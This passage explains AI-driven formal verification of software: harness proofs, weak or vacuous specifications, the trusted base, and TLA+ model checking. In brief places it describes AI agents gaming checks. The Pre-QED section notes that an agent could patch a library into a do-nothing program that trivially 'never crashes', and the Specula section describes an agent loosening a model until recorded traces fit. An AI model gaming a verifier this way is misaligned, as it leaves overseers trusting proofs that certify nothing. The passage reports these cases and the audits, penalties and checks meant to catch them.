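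Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the system turns a harness into a proof:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. It adds checks that turn memory errors and undefined behaviour (operations to which the C language gives no meaning) into crashes.
2. A tool combines the compiled program with a formal model of RISC-V and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem automatically.
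3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and the agent proves that one.

The last step gives the agent a way to cheat, because a program that does nothing never crashes. To discourage this, the system penalises patches, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for an audit.

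The project covered 239 harnesses. For each one, the theorem is that the program ends normally on every input under 64 MB, regardless of how the modelled operating system behaves or lays out memory. No fuzzer could try all these inputs, since there are more than 10^240 possible inputs that are exactly 100 bytes long.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, but generating them takes a lot of tokens, and Lim and colleagues list token use among the things that must improve before verification can become as routine as fuzzing.

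The agent also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to generate. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

The formal model covers single-threaded programs that include all their library code in one file. But Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic as saying that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" and load the standard C library, glibc, separately. Leip's team has started modeling x86, which is harder. The RISC-V version of one string-comparison function has 14 instructions, while the version that glibc selected for the team's x86 processor has 316. The team has proved a property of complete runs of an x86 program that includes glibc, but the proof assumes one specific processor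 and still covers only a single thread.

### What "no crash" leaves unproved

A proof that a program doesn't crash would miss the cent that the faulty `split_bill` loses, as would a fuzzer that looks only for crashes. Some harnesses do check results, for example by compressing data, decompressing it and comparing the output with the original. A proof for that harness also shows that the decompressed data matches the original.

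Lim and colleagues object mainly that a harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls. They illustrate this with a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The reading function wrongly limits each request to the total size of the stream instead of the amount that remains. The harness reads only once, from the start, where the two are equal, so the no-crash theorem is true. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream reads 16 bytes past the end.

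The harnesses also leave out many functions. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public and found that the harnesses called an average of 22.1% of each library's functions. They called 6.5% of the functions in cJSON, which reads the JSON data format, and 0.7% of those in the web cache Varnish. These figures overstate coverage, because they count a function as covered if it appears in the harness, whatever the arguments or the order of calls.

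Their alternative is a verification harness, which reads its input as a list of operations such as open, read and close. It skips any operation that breaks the library's rules of use, such as reading before opening. A proof about this harness would therefore cover every program that uses the library correctly. Agents wrote a harness for each of the 29 libraries, and the harnesses called an average of 89.3% of the functions. The researchers reviewed each harness by hand, so they left out the encryption libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because a harness for more than 2,000 functions would be too long to review properly.

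Proofs are harder for these new harnesses. An agent can follow a fixed sequence of calls from start to finish, but a sequence of any length needs an invariant, as the loop in `split_bill` did. Lim and colleagues have published the harnesses as challenges for others to prove. Run as ordinary fuzz tests, the harnesses have already found new bugs.

### Stronger properties

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code targets security properties instead of crashes. In November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that AlphaProof Code's agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that human experts decided what to prove, the agents wrote the proofs, and the work took four weeks.

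Published figures for the size of the proof differ. The summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement gives over three million lines of Lean, Schock reports over six million, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million. The amount that people had to check matters more, and Schock puts it at about 1% of the codebase. If that means 1% of six million lines of Lean, people had to check 60,000 lines, eight times the length of the C code that the original seL4 proof covered.

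The proofs cover selected guarantees of a test program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. They do not cover all of Signal's library, let alone the app. Like other proofs about encrypted messaging, they must also assume that attackers can't break the underlying ciphers.

DeepMind tested the system by putting two already fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. Both times, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure, which is more informative than a failed proof attempt. However, two known bugs are too few to show how often the system would catch a new one.

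Other projects have proved that code computes the right result. Anthropic used Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows its published standard. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) had agents prove 22 theorems about parts of another compression library. Under stated preconditions, each function uses memory safely and, if it finishes, returns the result defined by a mathematical model. The work took 1,595 agent sessions and exposed a case of undefined behaviour. People kept control of the models and specifications.

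### Writing the code and the proof together

An agent that verifies existing code has to prove properties of whatever the original programmers wrote, while one that also writes the code can choose a design with simple invariants.

Anthropic also had Claude write an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust, along with a Verus proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python. To check that the description was accurate, the team ran 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases. The other 850 or so programs hit edge cases that the team already knew about.

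Benchmark scores for this kind of work vary widely. In May 2026, Claude Code passed 98% of CLEVER, while the best published end-to-end score on the LeetCode problems in another benchmark, VeriContest, was 5.51%. CLEVER consists of 161 short problems adapted from HumanEval. For each problem, the model writes a formal specification in Lean and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It also writes a program and proves that it meets the reference. VeriContest uses competitive programming problems, which tend to need cleverer algorithms and therefore harder proofs.

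Scoring also makes a large difference. An end-to-end score counts a problem as solved only if every stage succeeds. A model with an independent 38% chance of getting each of the specification, the code and the proof right would solve only about 5.5% of problems. Claude Code is also an agent, so it can run the checker, read the errors and try again, which raises its score compared with a model that has to answer once. The two percentages are therefore weak evidence about whether code is harder to prove in one language than in another.

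Some tasks come with a specification built in. A translated program, for example, should behave like the original. Theorem's *lf-lean* applied this idea to *Logical Foundations*, a textbook written in Rocq. For each of the book's 1,276 statements, a tool generated a theorem that the Lean translation was equivalent to the original. Agents then wrote the translations and the proofs, completing 97% on their own. Six very hard statements blocked the rest. People spent about 15 hours on those six, and the agents then finished the remaining 33.

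Under the simplest definition of equivalence, any true statement would count as a translation of any other, so an agent could have translated a difficult theorem as "true". Theorem's definition also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond. Once people have reviewed a definition like this, they can reuse it for every translation between the two languages. Theorem argues that the same approach would work for refactoring and optimisation, where the new code should also do what the old code did. The approach doesn't help with a new feature whose behaviour nobody has described yet.

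### Finding bugs by trying to prove there are none

An unfinished proof attempt can still be useful. Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, wanted to prove that every transaction the network accepts can pay its fee. This is difficult because Monad accepts transactions using account balances that are a few blocks old, so the sender may have spent the money by the time a transaction runs. Monad therefore reserves part of each balance for fees.

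In 2025, the engineers found a mistake in the design while proving this property for a mathematical model of it. The design protected only the sender's reserve, although a transaction can also take money out of other accounts. In June 2026, they asked Claude Opus 4.8 to review the same flawed design document. It missed the mistake but found another bug, which they considered perhaps more subtle.

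Claude Opus 4.6 missed a later design bug in an ordinary review but found it when attempting a Rocq proof. Opus 4.8 later found the bug through review alone. Category Labs warns that these trials are too few for firm conclusions, and that newer models may have seen earlier discussions of the bug in training.

A bug that had crashed a machine on Monad's test network suggests that much of the benefit comes from the specification. Opus 4.8 could not find the bug from the C++ code and the design document, even in repeated trials. When the engineers then supplied a formal specification of the function and asked for a proof sketch, the model produced a wrong one. It found the bug only when they asked for a counterexample to the specification.

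Category Labs reports that agents often try to prove something false. They can spend days on the attempt, then find a counterexample as soon as someone asks for one. It therefore makes sense to write the specification and look for counterexamples before attempting a proof.

An informal proof attempt led to the discovery of the Rust compiler bug mentioned earlier. Safe Rust code should never misuse memory, and Anthropic asked Claude to argue that it doesn't. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model produced dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it because of the compiler bug, which was more than seven years old.

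Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, used a formal version of this approach on the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. With a couple of short prompts, Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 describe the code in Lean, and sometimes in the modelling language TLA+. This led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on the timing of events). Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding them doesn't show that the remaining code is correct. A proof covers only the model and specification it starts from, and here the AI had written those too. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells verification services, so it benefits if customers believe experts are still necessary.

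One way to check such a model is to test it against the real program. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), agents translated functions from CPython into Lean line by line and tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work. So far, 4,071 functions have passed, about 16% of CPython. The project has produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

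### What the proofs cost

AI has not made proofs shorter. The seL4 team wrote about 27 lines of proof for each line of C. *lf-lean* needed about 215,000 lines for 6,000 lines of source, or 36 to 1. Anthropic's figure of 33 lines per machine instruction would be higher per line of C, because one line of C usually becomes several instructions.

Human effort has fallen sharply. Theorem estimates that *lf-lean* would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand. With AI, people spent 15 hours on the six hardest statements, not counting the time spent building the tool that generated the specifications. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes a proof about part of the compiler for the programming language Move that took 27 working days with AI, against an estimated five to six months without it. Both comparisons rely on estimates because nobody did the same work by hand.

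This changes which software is worth verifying. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that much cheaper proofs would make verification affordable for far more programs. But verification still takes computing time, which grows with the length of the proof, and human time, which depends mostly on how much specification someone has to write and review. A long program with a short specification, such as a compression library that must return the original data, is therefore a better candidate than a short program with dozens of special cases.

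### Keeping proofs up to date

A proof applies to one version of a program. In Anthropic's system, even a new compiler version can change the machine code and require a new proof. The tool can generate the new theorem, but an agent still has to prove it.

Category Labs says proofs often take agents days to complete, so repairing one could plausibly take two days. At the business-software company described earlier, the average developer opened about two pull requests per working day. If each one broke a proof that took two days to repair, about four repairs per developer would be under way at any time, and colleagues would often change the code again before a repair was finished.

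Agents can handle at least some of this work. When Category Labs changed its design to let users adjust their reserves, OpenAI's coding agent Codex updated the old model and proved the fee property again with almost no help.

Even an updated model can differ from the code if the code changes separately. The C++ bug on Monad's test network arose because one group changed what it meant to read an account balance while another was writing code that relied on the old meaning. The proof about the model remained valid, but the code no longer matched the model. Category Labs says that proving the C++ function equivalent to the model would have caught the bug, and it later completed that proof.

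Dividing a program into parts with fixed specifications means each change affects fewer proofs, because proofs about the calling code rely only on those specifications. Theorem found that small parts also help the agents. In *lf-lean*, the agents never succeeded when asked to translate a statement along with more than nine others it depended on, so Theorem gave them the parts they had already verified and asked for one new statement at a time.

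Stable code such as parsers, compression and encryption is easier to keep verified than a product that changes every day. A team working on a fast-changing product could run property-based tests on every change and update the proofs only before a release. Between releases, the proofs would apply to an older version of the program.

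## Whether the specification says what was meant

Suppose an agent writes this verified version of `split_bill`:

```dafny
method split_bill(total: int, n: int) returns (shares: seq<int>)
  requires total >= 0 && n >= 1
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |shares| ==> shares[k] >= 0
{
  shares := seq(n, i => 0);
}
```

The method for splitting a restaurant bill charges everyone nothing. Dafny accepts it because the only postcondition is that no share is negative. The proof is valid for every bill and every group, but the specification doesn't require the shares to add up to the bill.

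A specification is vacuous if it is so weak or so detached from the code that wrong programs satisfy it. A contradictory precondition can cause this. If a precondition requires `total` to be both at least 0 and below 0, no input qualifies, and Dafny can prove any postcondition. Verified code that called the method would expose the mistake, because Dafny could never prove that the call was allowed. Unverified code would call it without any warning.

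Impossible conditions can be hard to spot. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a model that translated into Lean the false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x* + 2) = 51. The correct value is 45. The model declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the condition never holds and the false claim is provable.

### Three meanings of "verified"

Projects that generate verified code often report a single number, the share of programs that the verifier accepted. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, replace it with three questions:

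1. Does the verifier accept the proof?
2. Does the proof refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification match the request?

For the second question, they checked whether at least one postcondition mentions a predicate or function from a separate specification file. They applied this check to their reproduction of a 2025 system in which a model writes each program in Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples for HumanEval. Of those, 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to the specification, and 94.7% had no postcondition. On two harder problem sets, 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted samples referred to the specification.

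These figures are less damning than they sound, because the original system did not request postconditions. The example in its prompt was a method without one, followed by tests that Dafny assumes will pass and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues also point out that failing the reference check doesn't prove a specification empty. The whole requirement for a method that doubles a number can be written as `ensures r == 2 * x`, which mentions no other definition. Most of the code was good, since 92.6% of the samples passed HumanEval's standard tests. But Dafny's acceptance was little evidence of that, because for most samples it had proved only basic facts, such as that the method eventually stops.

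The researchers' own system writes a separate specification and rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to it. That leaves the third question, whether the specification says what was meant. Their example is a predicate called `MaxCorrect`, which is supposed to describe the largest number in a list but accepts any number that isn't negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore has a valid proof that refers to the specification, even though the correct answer is 7.

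On one set of Rust problems, 124 of the system's 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On another, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) did. A weak specification could cause these failures, but so could a faulty translation from Dafny to Rust or a mistake in the tests. The researchers therefore checked the specifications of the 1,316 programs in the second set that passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of those specifications (41%) passed the check, so the system got the code right more often than the specification.

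### How well models write specifications

Other benchmarks score the specification itself, and the results depend heavily on the scoring method. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores. It gave agents a Python program and asked for a Lean version with theorems and proofs about it. A judge model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the agent's theorems matched a human-curated reference set. Codex averaged 0.102 and Claude Code 0.098. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average, 0.156, on a somewhat different set of tasks. These figures are average ratings, not the share of theorems that matched.

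The judge's scores support only a rough conclusion, because nobody calibrated that judge against people. The researchers compared a different judge model with five human raters. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.61, but at only about 0.38 by rank order, so it often ordered theorems differently from people. The published scores came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also the model behind Claude Code in the experiment. An agent could also lose points for proving sensible theorems that the curators hadn't chosen. CLEVER, on which Claude Code scored 98%, uses shorter problems and a machine-checked proof instead of a judge.

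*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates specifications by running them on test cases. Its 581 tasks come from the programming competition site Codeforces, and each asks for a precondition and a postcondition in Verus. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of the tasks, and the other leading models did so on 51.1% to 57.8%. Models often failed to specify problems that they could solve in code. A model that judged the specifications by reading them missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

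The largest of these studies, *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), examined 13,716 model-written Verus files for 762 tasks. Only 42.3% of the files that Verus accepted also passed checks that the specification was nontrivial, gave the right verdict on sample inputs and outputs, and was equivalent to a reference. Higher acceptance rates did not consistently go with better specifications, so a team that picks a tool by its acceptance rate may get one that writes looser specifications.

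### Running a specification on right and wrong outputs

Sample inputs and outputs can test a specification before any code exists. Lahiri describes the procedure:

1. Collect some inputs with their correct outputs.
2. Check that the specification accepts each pair. If it rejects one, it is too strict.
3. Change each output to a wrong one, and count how many of the wrong outputs the specification rejects. If it accepts many of them, it is too weak.

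The third step resembles mutation testing, except that it introduces faults into the outputs instead of the code. The table applies three possible specifications of `split_bill` to a bill of 1,000 cents for three people, assuming that the first person should pay the odd cent.

| Output | No share is negative | The shares add up to the bill | All three properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 334, 333, 333 (right) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
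| 0, 0, 0 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 333, 333, 333 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 1,000, 0, 0 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| 333, 333, 334 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The three specifications catch none, two and three of the four wrong outputs, respectively. These counts depend on which wrong outputs are chosen. If all four had contained negative numbers, the vacuous specification would have caught all four. Lahiri therefore recommends using wrong outputs that resemble the mistakes people and models make.

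This can catch errors that experts overlook. Lahiri gives the example of a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two arrays have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both arrays, and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. The specification should also have required every element the arrays share to appear in the result. In the same evaluation, the automated checks found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two with inconsistencies from copy-and-paste errors.

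Many formal specifications can't be run directly because they contain statements about all numbers or all positions in a list. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus to compile more of these statements into ordinary code. They took some of their test cases from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that competitors devise to break each other's programs. The hacks exposed faulty specifications that the official tests had missed. *VeriContest* (2026) provides correct and incorrect outputs for each of its 1,006 problems, which can be used for the same kind of check.

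A finite set of cases can still miss many errors in a specification. In the study by Wang and colleagues, sample inputs and outputs ruled out 23.6% of the specifications that Verus had accepted. Verus could prove only 63.2% of the remaining specifications equivalent to the reference.

Postconditions can also find bugs in existing programs. Lahiri reports that model-written postconditions caught one in eight bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. The bugs they caught included some that an older tool had missed. That tool infers a program's properties from its runs, so the properties describe what the code does even when the code is wrong.

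### Asking about the cases where readings differ

Sample outputs don't help if nobody has decided which outputs are right. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, gets those decisions from the user:

1. A model writes several candidate programs and some tests from the user's request.
2. The system looks for tests on which the candidates disagree.
3. It shows the user one of these tests and asks whether the expected result is right. The user can answer yes, no or undefined.
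4. It discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, and asks about another test if necessary.

In one example, a user asked for code to find the elements that two lists share. In one test, the correct result for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] was given as [2, 2]. The user rejected this test, which established that the result should not contain duplicates. For `split_bill`, a useful question would be whether 1,000 cents split among three people may come out as 333, 333 and 334. The restaurant's manager could answer that without reading code or logic.

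In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. They also found the work less mentally demanding, and the tests they approved remained useful for checking later changes. The study was small and used benchmark problems. Lahiri notes that generating enough candidates becomes expensive for large pieces of code. The method also relies on the candidates behaving differently. If they all lose the remainder, no test can distinguish them, so the user doesn't find out about the missing cent.

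### Comparing two specifications

A verifier can compare two specifications on every possible input. Suppose a model has written a precondition *P* and a postcondition *Q*, and a reference specification has *P*₀ and *Q*₀. Wang and colleagues use Verus to try to prove four implications. In the table, the reference is the earlier three-property specification of `split_bill`.

| Implication | What a failure suggests about the new specification | Example for `split_bill` |
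|---|---|---|
| *P*₀ ⇒ *P* | It forbids inputs that the reference allows | It requires at least one cent per person |
| *P* ⇒ *P*₀ | It allows inputs that the reference forbids | It allows a group of zero people |
| *Q* ⇒ *Q*₀ | It accepts outputs that the reference rejects | It leaves out the sum |
| *Q*₀ ⇒ *Q* | It rejects outputs that the reference accepts | It requires all the shares to be equal |

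If Verus proves all four, the specifications are equivalent. If it doesn't, they may still be equivalent, because Verus may not have found the proof. The method also compares the postconditions on inputs that neither specification allows, such as a group of zero people, so two specifications could fail the comparison only because they treat those inputs differently.

A real difference between a generated specification and the reference doesn't show which is wrong, and sometimes the reference is. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of the 762 references in their study as suspicious, and reviewers judged 36 of those probably defective. When the researchers restored a missing guarantee to one of these, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent to the corrected version.

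Ordinary projects have no reference to check a specification against, but two models, or a model and a person, can each write a specification from the same request. The user can then decide any point on which the two specifications differ. As with code and tests, comparing them won't reveal a misreading that both share.

Evidence from older software is mixed on how often programmers working separately make the same mistake. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, ran random programs through several compilers and never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which independently written versions of a program shared a substantial number of errors. Compiler authors also work from a long, detailed standard rather than a one-line request.

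### What a proof takes for granted

Even with a good specification, a proof depends on its trusted base, which is everything that must be assumed correct. For `split_bill`, this includes Dafny, the solver Z3, the compiler that turns the verified code into a running program, and the machine it runs on. The code that calls `split_bill` can also introduce errors. If a payment page passes the bill in euros instead of cents, the shares will add up to the wrong amount without breaking any postcondition.

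*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems that run across several machines. Each system had a machine-checked proof. Eleven of the bugs were in or around the unverified layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk. For example, one server was written as if a single network read would always return a complete request, so it crashed when part of a request arrived later.

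Two more bugs were in specifications. One of the systems, IronFleet, had code to stop it from carrying out the same request twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification didn't require the protection. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, since they understood the guarantee differently. But an application that needed this protection could not have relied on the proof to guarantee it.

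The other three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's package contained a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries, so the solver crashed. The build tool then read only the first part of Dafny's output, did not detect the crash and reported that verification had succeeded. It would have reported success for any program, including one with a false assertion.

In more than eight months, the researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, the rules by which the machines coordinate. A year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs. Those systems are much larger and have far more users, so the researchers warn against comparing bug counts directly. The absence of protocol bugs is still good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts they covered.

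Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested CompCert, the verified compiler. Their random programs exposed six bugs in its unverified front end that silently produced wrong code. One made CompCert evaluate a true comparison as false. Two other bugs came from the model of the processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The assembler, which runs next, rejected the oversized numbers, so these bugs produced no wrong code. The researchers found no bugs in the verified middle of CompCert, although they found some in that part of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to more of that code.

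*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two cryptographic libraries. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused real decryption failures in the part of Signal's protocol meant to withstand quantum computers. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, also reports a mistake in a specification. According to its *Cryspen Series* (2026), the mathematical definition of one decompression step used the wrong rounding constant, so a valid proof would have shown that the code matched the wrong formula. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with the libraries' developer, but anyone can check the constant against the published standard.

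Ordinary testing can check much of the trusted base. Fonseca and colleagues built tests that detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found. The tests deliver network packets twice or out of order, interrupt writes to disk, and give the verifier programs that it should reject. They also built a tool that disables random pieces of verified code and checks whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification may not require what that code does. The tool needed an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function, to rediscover the missing protection against repeated requests.

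### Reviewing the specification instead of the code

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, the programmer Alperen Keles (2026) proposes that people stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and say instead which properties of which program someone has proved. Keles argues that a failing test produces a bug report, which a person can read, reproduce and understand. A proof makes a claim about every possible input, but a mistake in the definitions, the model of the machine or the prover can undermine the whole claim, and those parts are hard for people to check.

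Keles argues that until recently readers could assume a verified system had a meaningful specification, because proofs took years, researchers staked their reputations on them, and other experts reviewed the results. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by about a thousand, far more than anyone can review in the old way. Proofs about compiled programs, such as Anthropic's, remove the need to trust the compiler, but they still depend on models of the processor and of Linux. Keles gives Anthropic and Google DeepMind credit for stating such limits in their announcements.

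Fonseca and colleagues point out that specifications are often shorter and simpler than the code, which is a reason to rely on them. Proofs also help, because a verified component can break a property it is supposed to have only if the code has a bug and the specification or the verifier has a matching bug that hides it. Lahiri expects specifications to become the main way people tell machines what software should do, because many users will never look at the code.

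Readers can misjudge even a short specification. Experts approved the two-condition specification for common elements even though it accepted an empty list. Fonseca and colleagues, who were looking for faults, did not notice at first that IronFleet's specification allowed repeated requests. Reviewers are therefore better off if they can test some wrong outputs against the specification instead of only reading it.

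Some software also has no short specification. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. An engine has a well-defined job, but the right shape for a seat depends on who sits in it and what they like, and no formula captures that. Developers can still prove individual facts about an interface, such as that a button always responds, but those proofs don't show that the interface is good.

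Keles is optimistic about formal verification and objects mainly to vague claims about it. A precise claim about the correct `split_bill` would be that, for any non-negative bill and any group of at least one person, Dafny has proved three things: the function returns one share per person, the shares add up to the bill, and no two shares differ by more than one cent. A restaurant manager reading this claim can see that it leaves out who pays the odd cent.

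## Model checking and deterministic simulation for concurrency and faults

Nothing else in a program can interfere with `split_bill` while it runs. A payment service, however, handles many requests at once, its machines can crash, and its messages can arrive late or twice. Functions that each pass their own tests can still fail when their steps interleave.

Suppose an account holds 100 euros and two payments of 80 arrive together. Each payment first reads the balance (R). If it read at least 80, it then pays out the money and writes the new balance (W). Otherwise, its second step refuses the payment. The four steps can happen in six orders:

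| Order | Outcome |
|---|---|
| R1, W1, R2, W2 | Payment 1 goes through, and payment 2 reads 20 and fails |
| R2, W2, R1, W1 | Payment 2 goes through, and payment 1 reads 20 and fails |
| R1, R2, W1, W2 | Both go through |
| R1, R2, W2, W1 | Both go through |
| R2, R1, W1, W2 | Both go through |
| R2, R1, W2, W1 | Both go through |

In the last four orders, both payments read 100 before either writes. The service pays out 160 euros and records a balance of 20.

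A test that makes one payment after the other runs only the first two orders, whatever amounts a generator picks. If the payments instead start at random moments within the same second, and each takes a millisecond between reading and writing, they overlap only about 0.2% of the time. When the test fails, it will almost certainly pass on the next run.

Two payments with *k* steps each can interleave in (2*k*)!/(*k*!)² orders. With ten steps each, that is 184,756 orders, and a third ten-step payment raises the number to about 5.6 trillion. Crashes add more cases. If a machine crashes after paying out the money but before writing the balance, it can pay again when it retries.

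### Model checking step by step

Model checking searches these orders by machine. The developer first writes a model, a simplified description of the system's possible states and the steps between them. This is the payment service in TLA+, the best-known language for such models, without the file's header:

```tla
VARIABLES balance, paid, next, seen

Init == /\ balance = 100
        /\ paid = 0
        /\ next = [p \in {1, 2} |-> "read"]
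        /\ seen = [p \in {1, 2} |-> 0]

Read(p) == /\ next[p] = "read"
           /\ seen' = [seen EXCEPT ![p] = balance]
           /\ next' = [next EXCEPT ![p] = "write"]
           /\ UNCHANGED <<balance, paid>>

Write(p) == /\ next[p] = "write"
            /\ next' = [next EXCEPT ![p] = "done"]
            /\ IF seen[p] >= 80
               THEN balance' = seen[p] - 80 /\ paid' = paid + 80
               ELSE UNCHANGED <<balance, paid>>
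            /\ UNCHANGED seen

Next == \E p \in {1, 2} : Read(p) \/ Write(p)

NoOverspend == paid <= 100
```

`Init` describes the starting state. `Read` and `Write` are the possible steps, and a prime, as in `balance'`, marks a variable's value after the step. `Next` allows either payment to take its next step at any time. `NoOverspend` is the invariant.

Quint is a specification language with the same underlying logic as TLA+, but it looks more like an ordinary programming language. P is another specification language, in which engineers describe a system as state machines that send one another messages. Amazon Web Services develops P and uses it to check the designs of services such as its S3 storage.

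TLC, the usual checker for TLA+, begins with the starting state and applies every possible step. It checks the invariant in each new state, then applies every possible step to that one, and continues until nothing new appears. The payment model has only 13 distinct states, because many orders lead to the same one. All four faulty orders end in a single state that breaks the invariant, and TLC reports a shortest route to it:

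| Step | Balance | Paid out |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 |
| Payment 1 reads 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Payment 2 reads 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Payment 1 writes | 20 | 80 |
| Payment 2 writes | 20 | 160 |

The choice of invariant matters as much here as in a property-based test. TLC would find no violation of the seemingly obvious invariant "the balance never falls below zero", because it holds in all 13 states.

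### State explosion

Real systems have far more states. Ten variables with ten possible values each can combine in 10 billion ways, and every extra variable multiplies the total again. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that writes TLA+ models of existing software and checks them. For one part of CometBFT, which keeps a blockchain's machines in agreement, TLC generated 1.9 billion states, 393 million of them distinct.

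Developers keep the search manageable by leaving out details, limiting the number of payments or crashes, and stopping at a certain depth. A clean result holds only within those limits, so checking two payments doesn't rule out bugs that need three. Small searches can still find many bugs. Of the 200 bugs that Specula found by model checking, 187 came from TLC's systematic search, and the median counterexample had nine steps. But such searches may miss bugs that need longer sequences.

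### Safety and liveness

Such systems have two kinds of properties, safety and liveness. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) defines safety as nothing bad ever happening and liveness as something good eventually happening. `NoOverspend` is a safety property. A liveness property would be that the service eventually accepts or refuses every payment. The service needs both, because it could satisfy `NoOverspend` by never answering any request.

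A counterexample to a safety property ends at the step that violates it, but a counterexample to a liveness property usually has to show a run that could continue forever, such as servers that keep holding elections without ever choosing a leader. To check liveness, the model also needs a fairness assumption, which rules out runs where a step stays possible forever but never happens. Without one, TLC could report a counterexample in which payment 1 never takes its next step.

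### Whether the model matches the code

A developer could fix the payment model by combining `Read` and `Write` into one step. TLC would then find no overspending, but the real service would still have the bug until somebody added a lock or a database transaction to the code.

Trace validation looks for such mismatches by comparing recorded runs with the model:

1. The developer adds logging to the real code, so that it records each step and the relevant values.
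2. The system runs, producing a log called a trace.
3. TLC checks whether the model could go through the same sequence of states.

If the log shows that both payments read 100 before either wrote, the model that combines the read and write into one step can't reproduce that order, so the check fails.

A model that allows everything would pass trace validation, so an agent trying to make the traces fit may make the model too permissive. Cheng, Su and colleagues give an example from the database Kudu, which uses Raft, a protocol that keeps logs on several servers in agreement. When a recorded run didn't fit the model, the agent changed the model so that a server could always overwrite the end of its log. The run then fitted, but the model also let a delayed message delete an entry that the servers had already agreed on. Model checking exposed the error because the changed model violated the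 invariant that servers never disagree about such entries.

Trace validation detects when a model forbids behavior recorded from the real system, and checking invariants detects when the model allows states it should rule out. Neither helps with code that did not run during recording.

### How well language models write TLA+

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang et al., 2025) tests how well language models write TLA+ specifications of eleven real systems, ranging from small locks to databases that run on several machines. It scores each specification on four measures: whether its syntax is valid, how much of it TLC can run without errors, how much of the real system's recorded behaviour it matches (conformance), and how many given invariants it satisfies.

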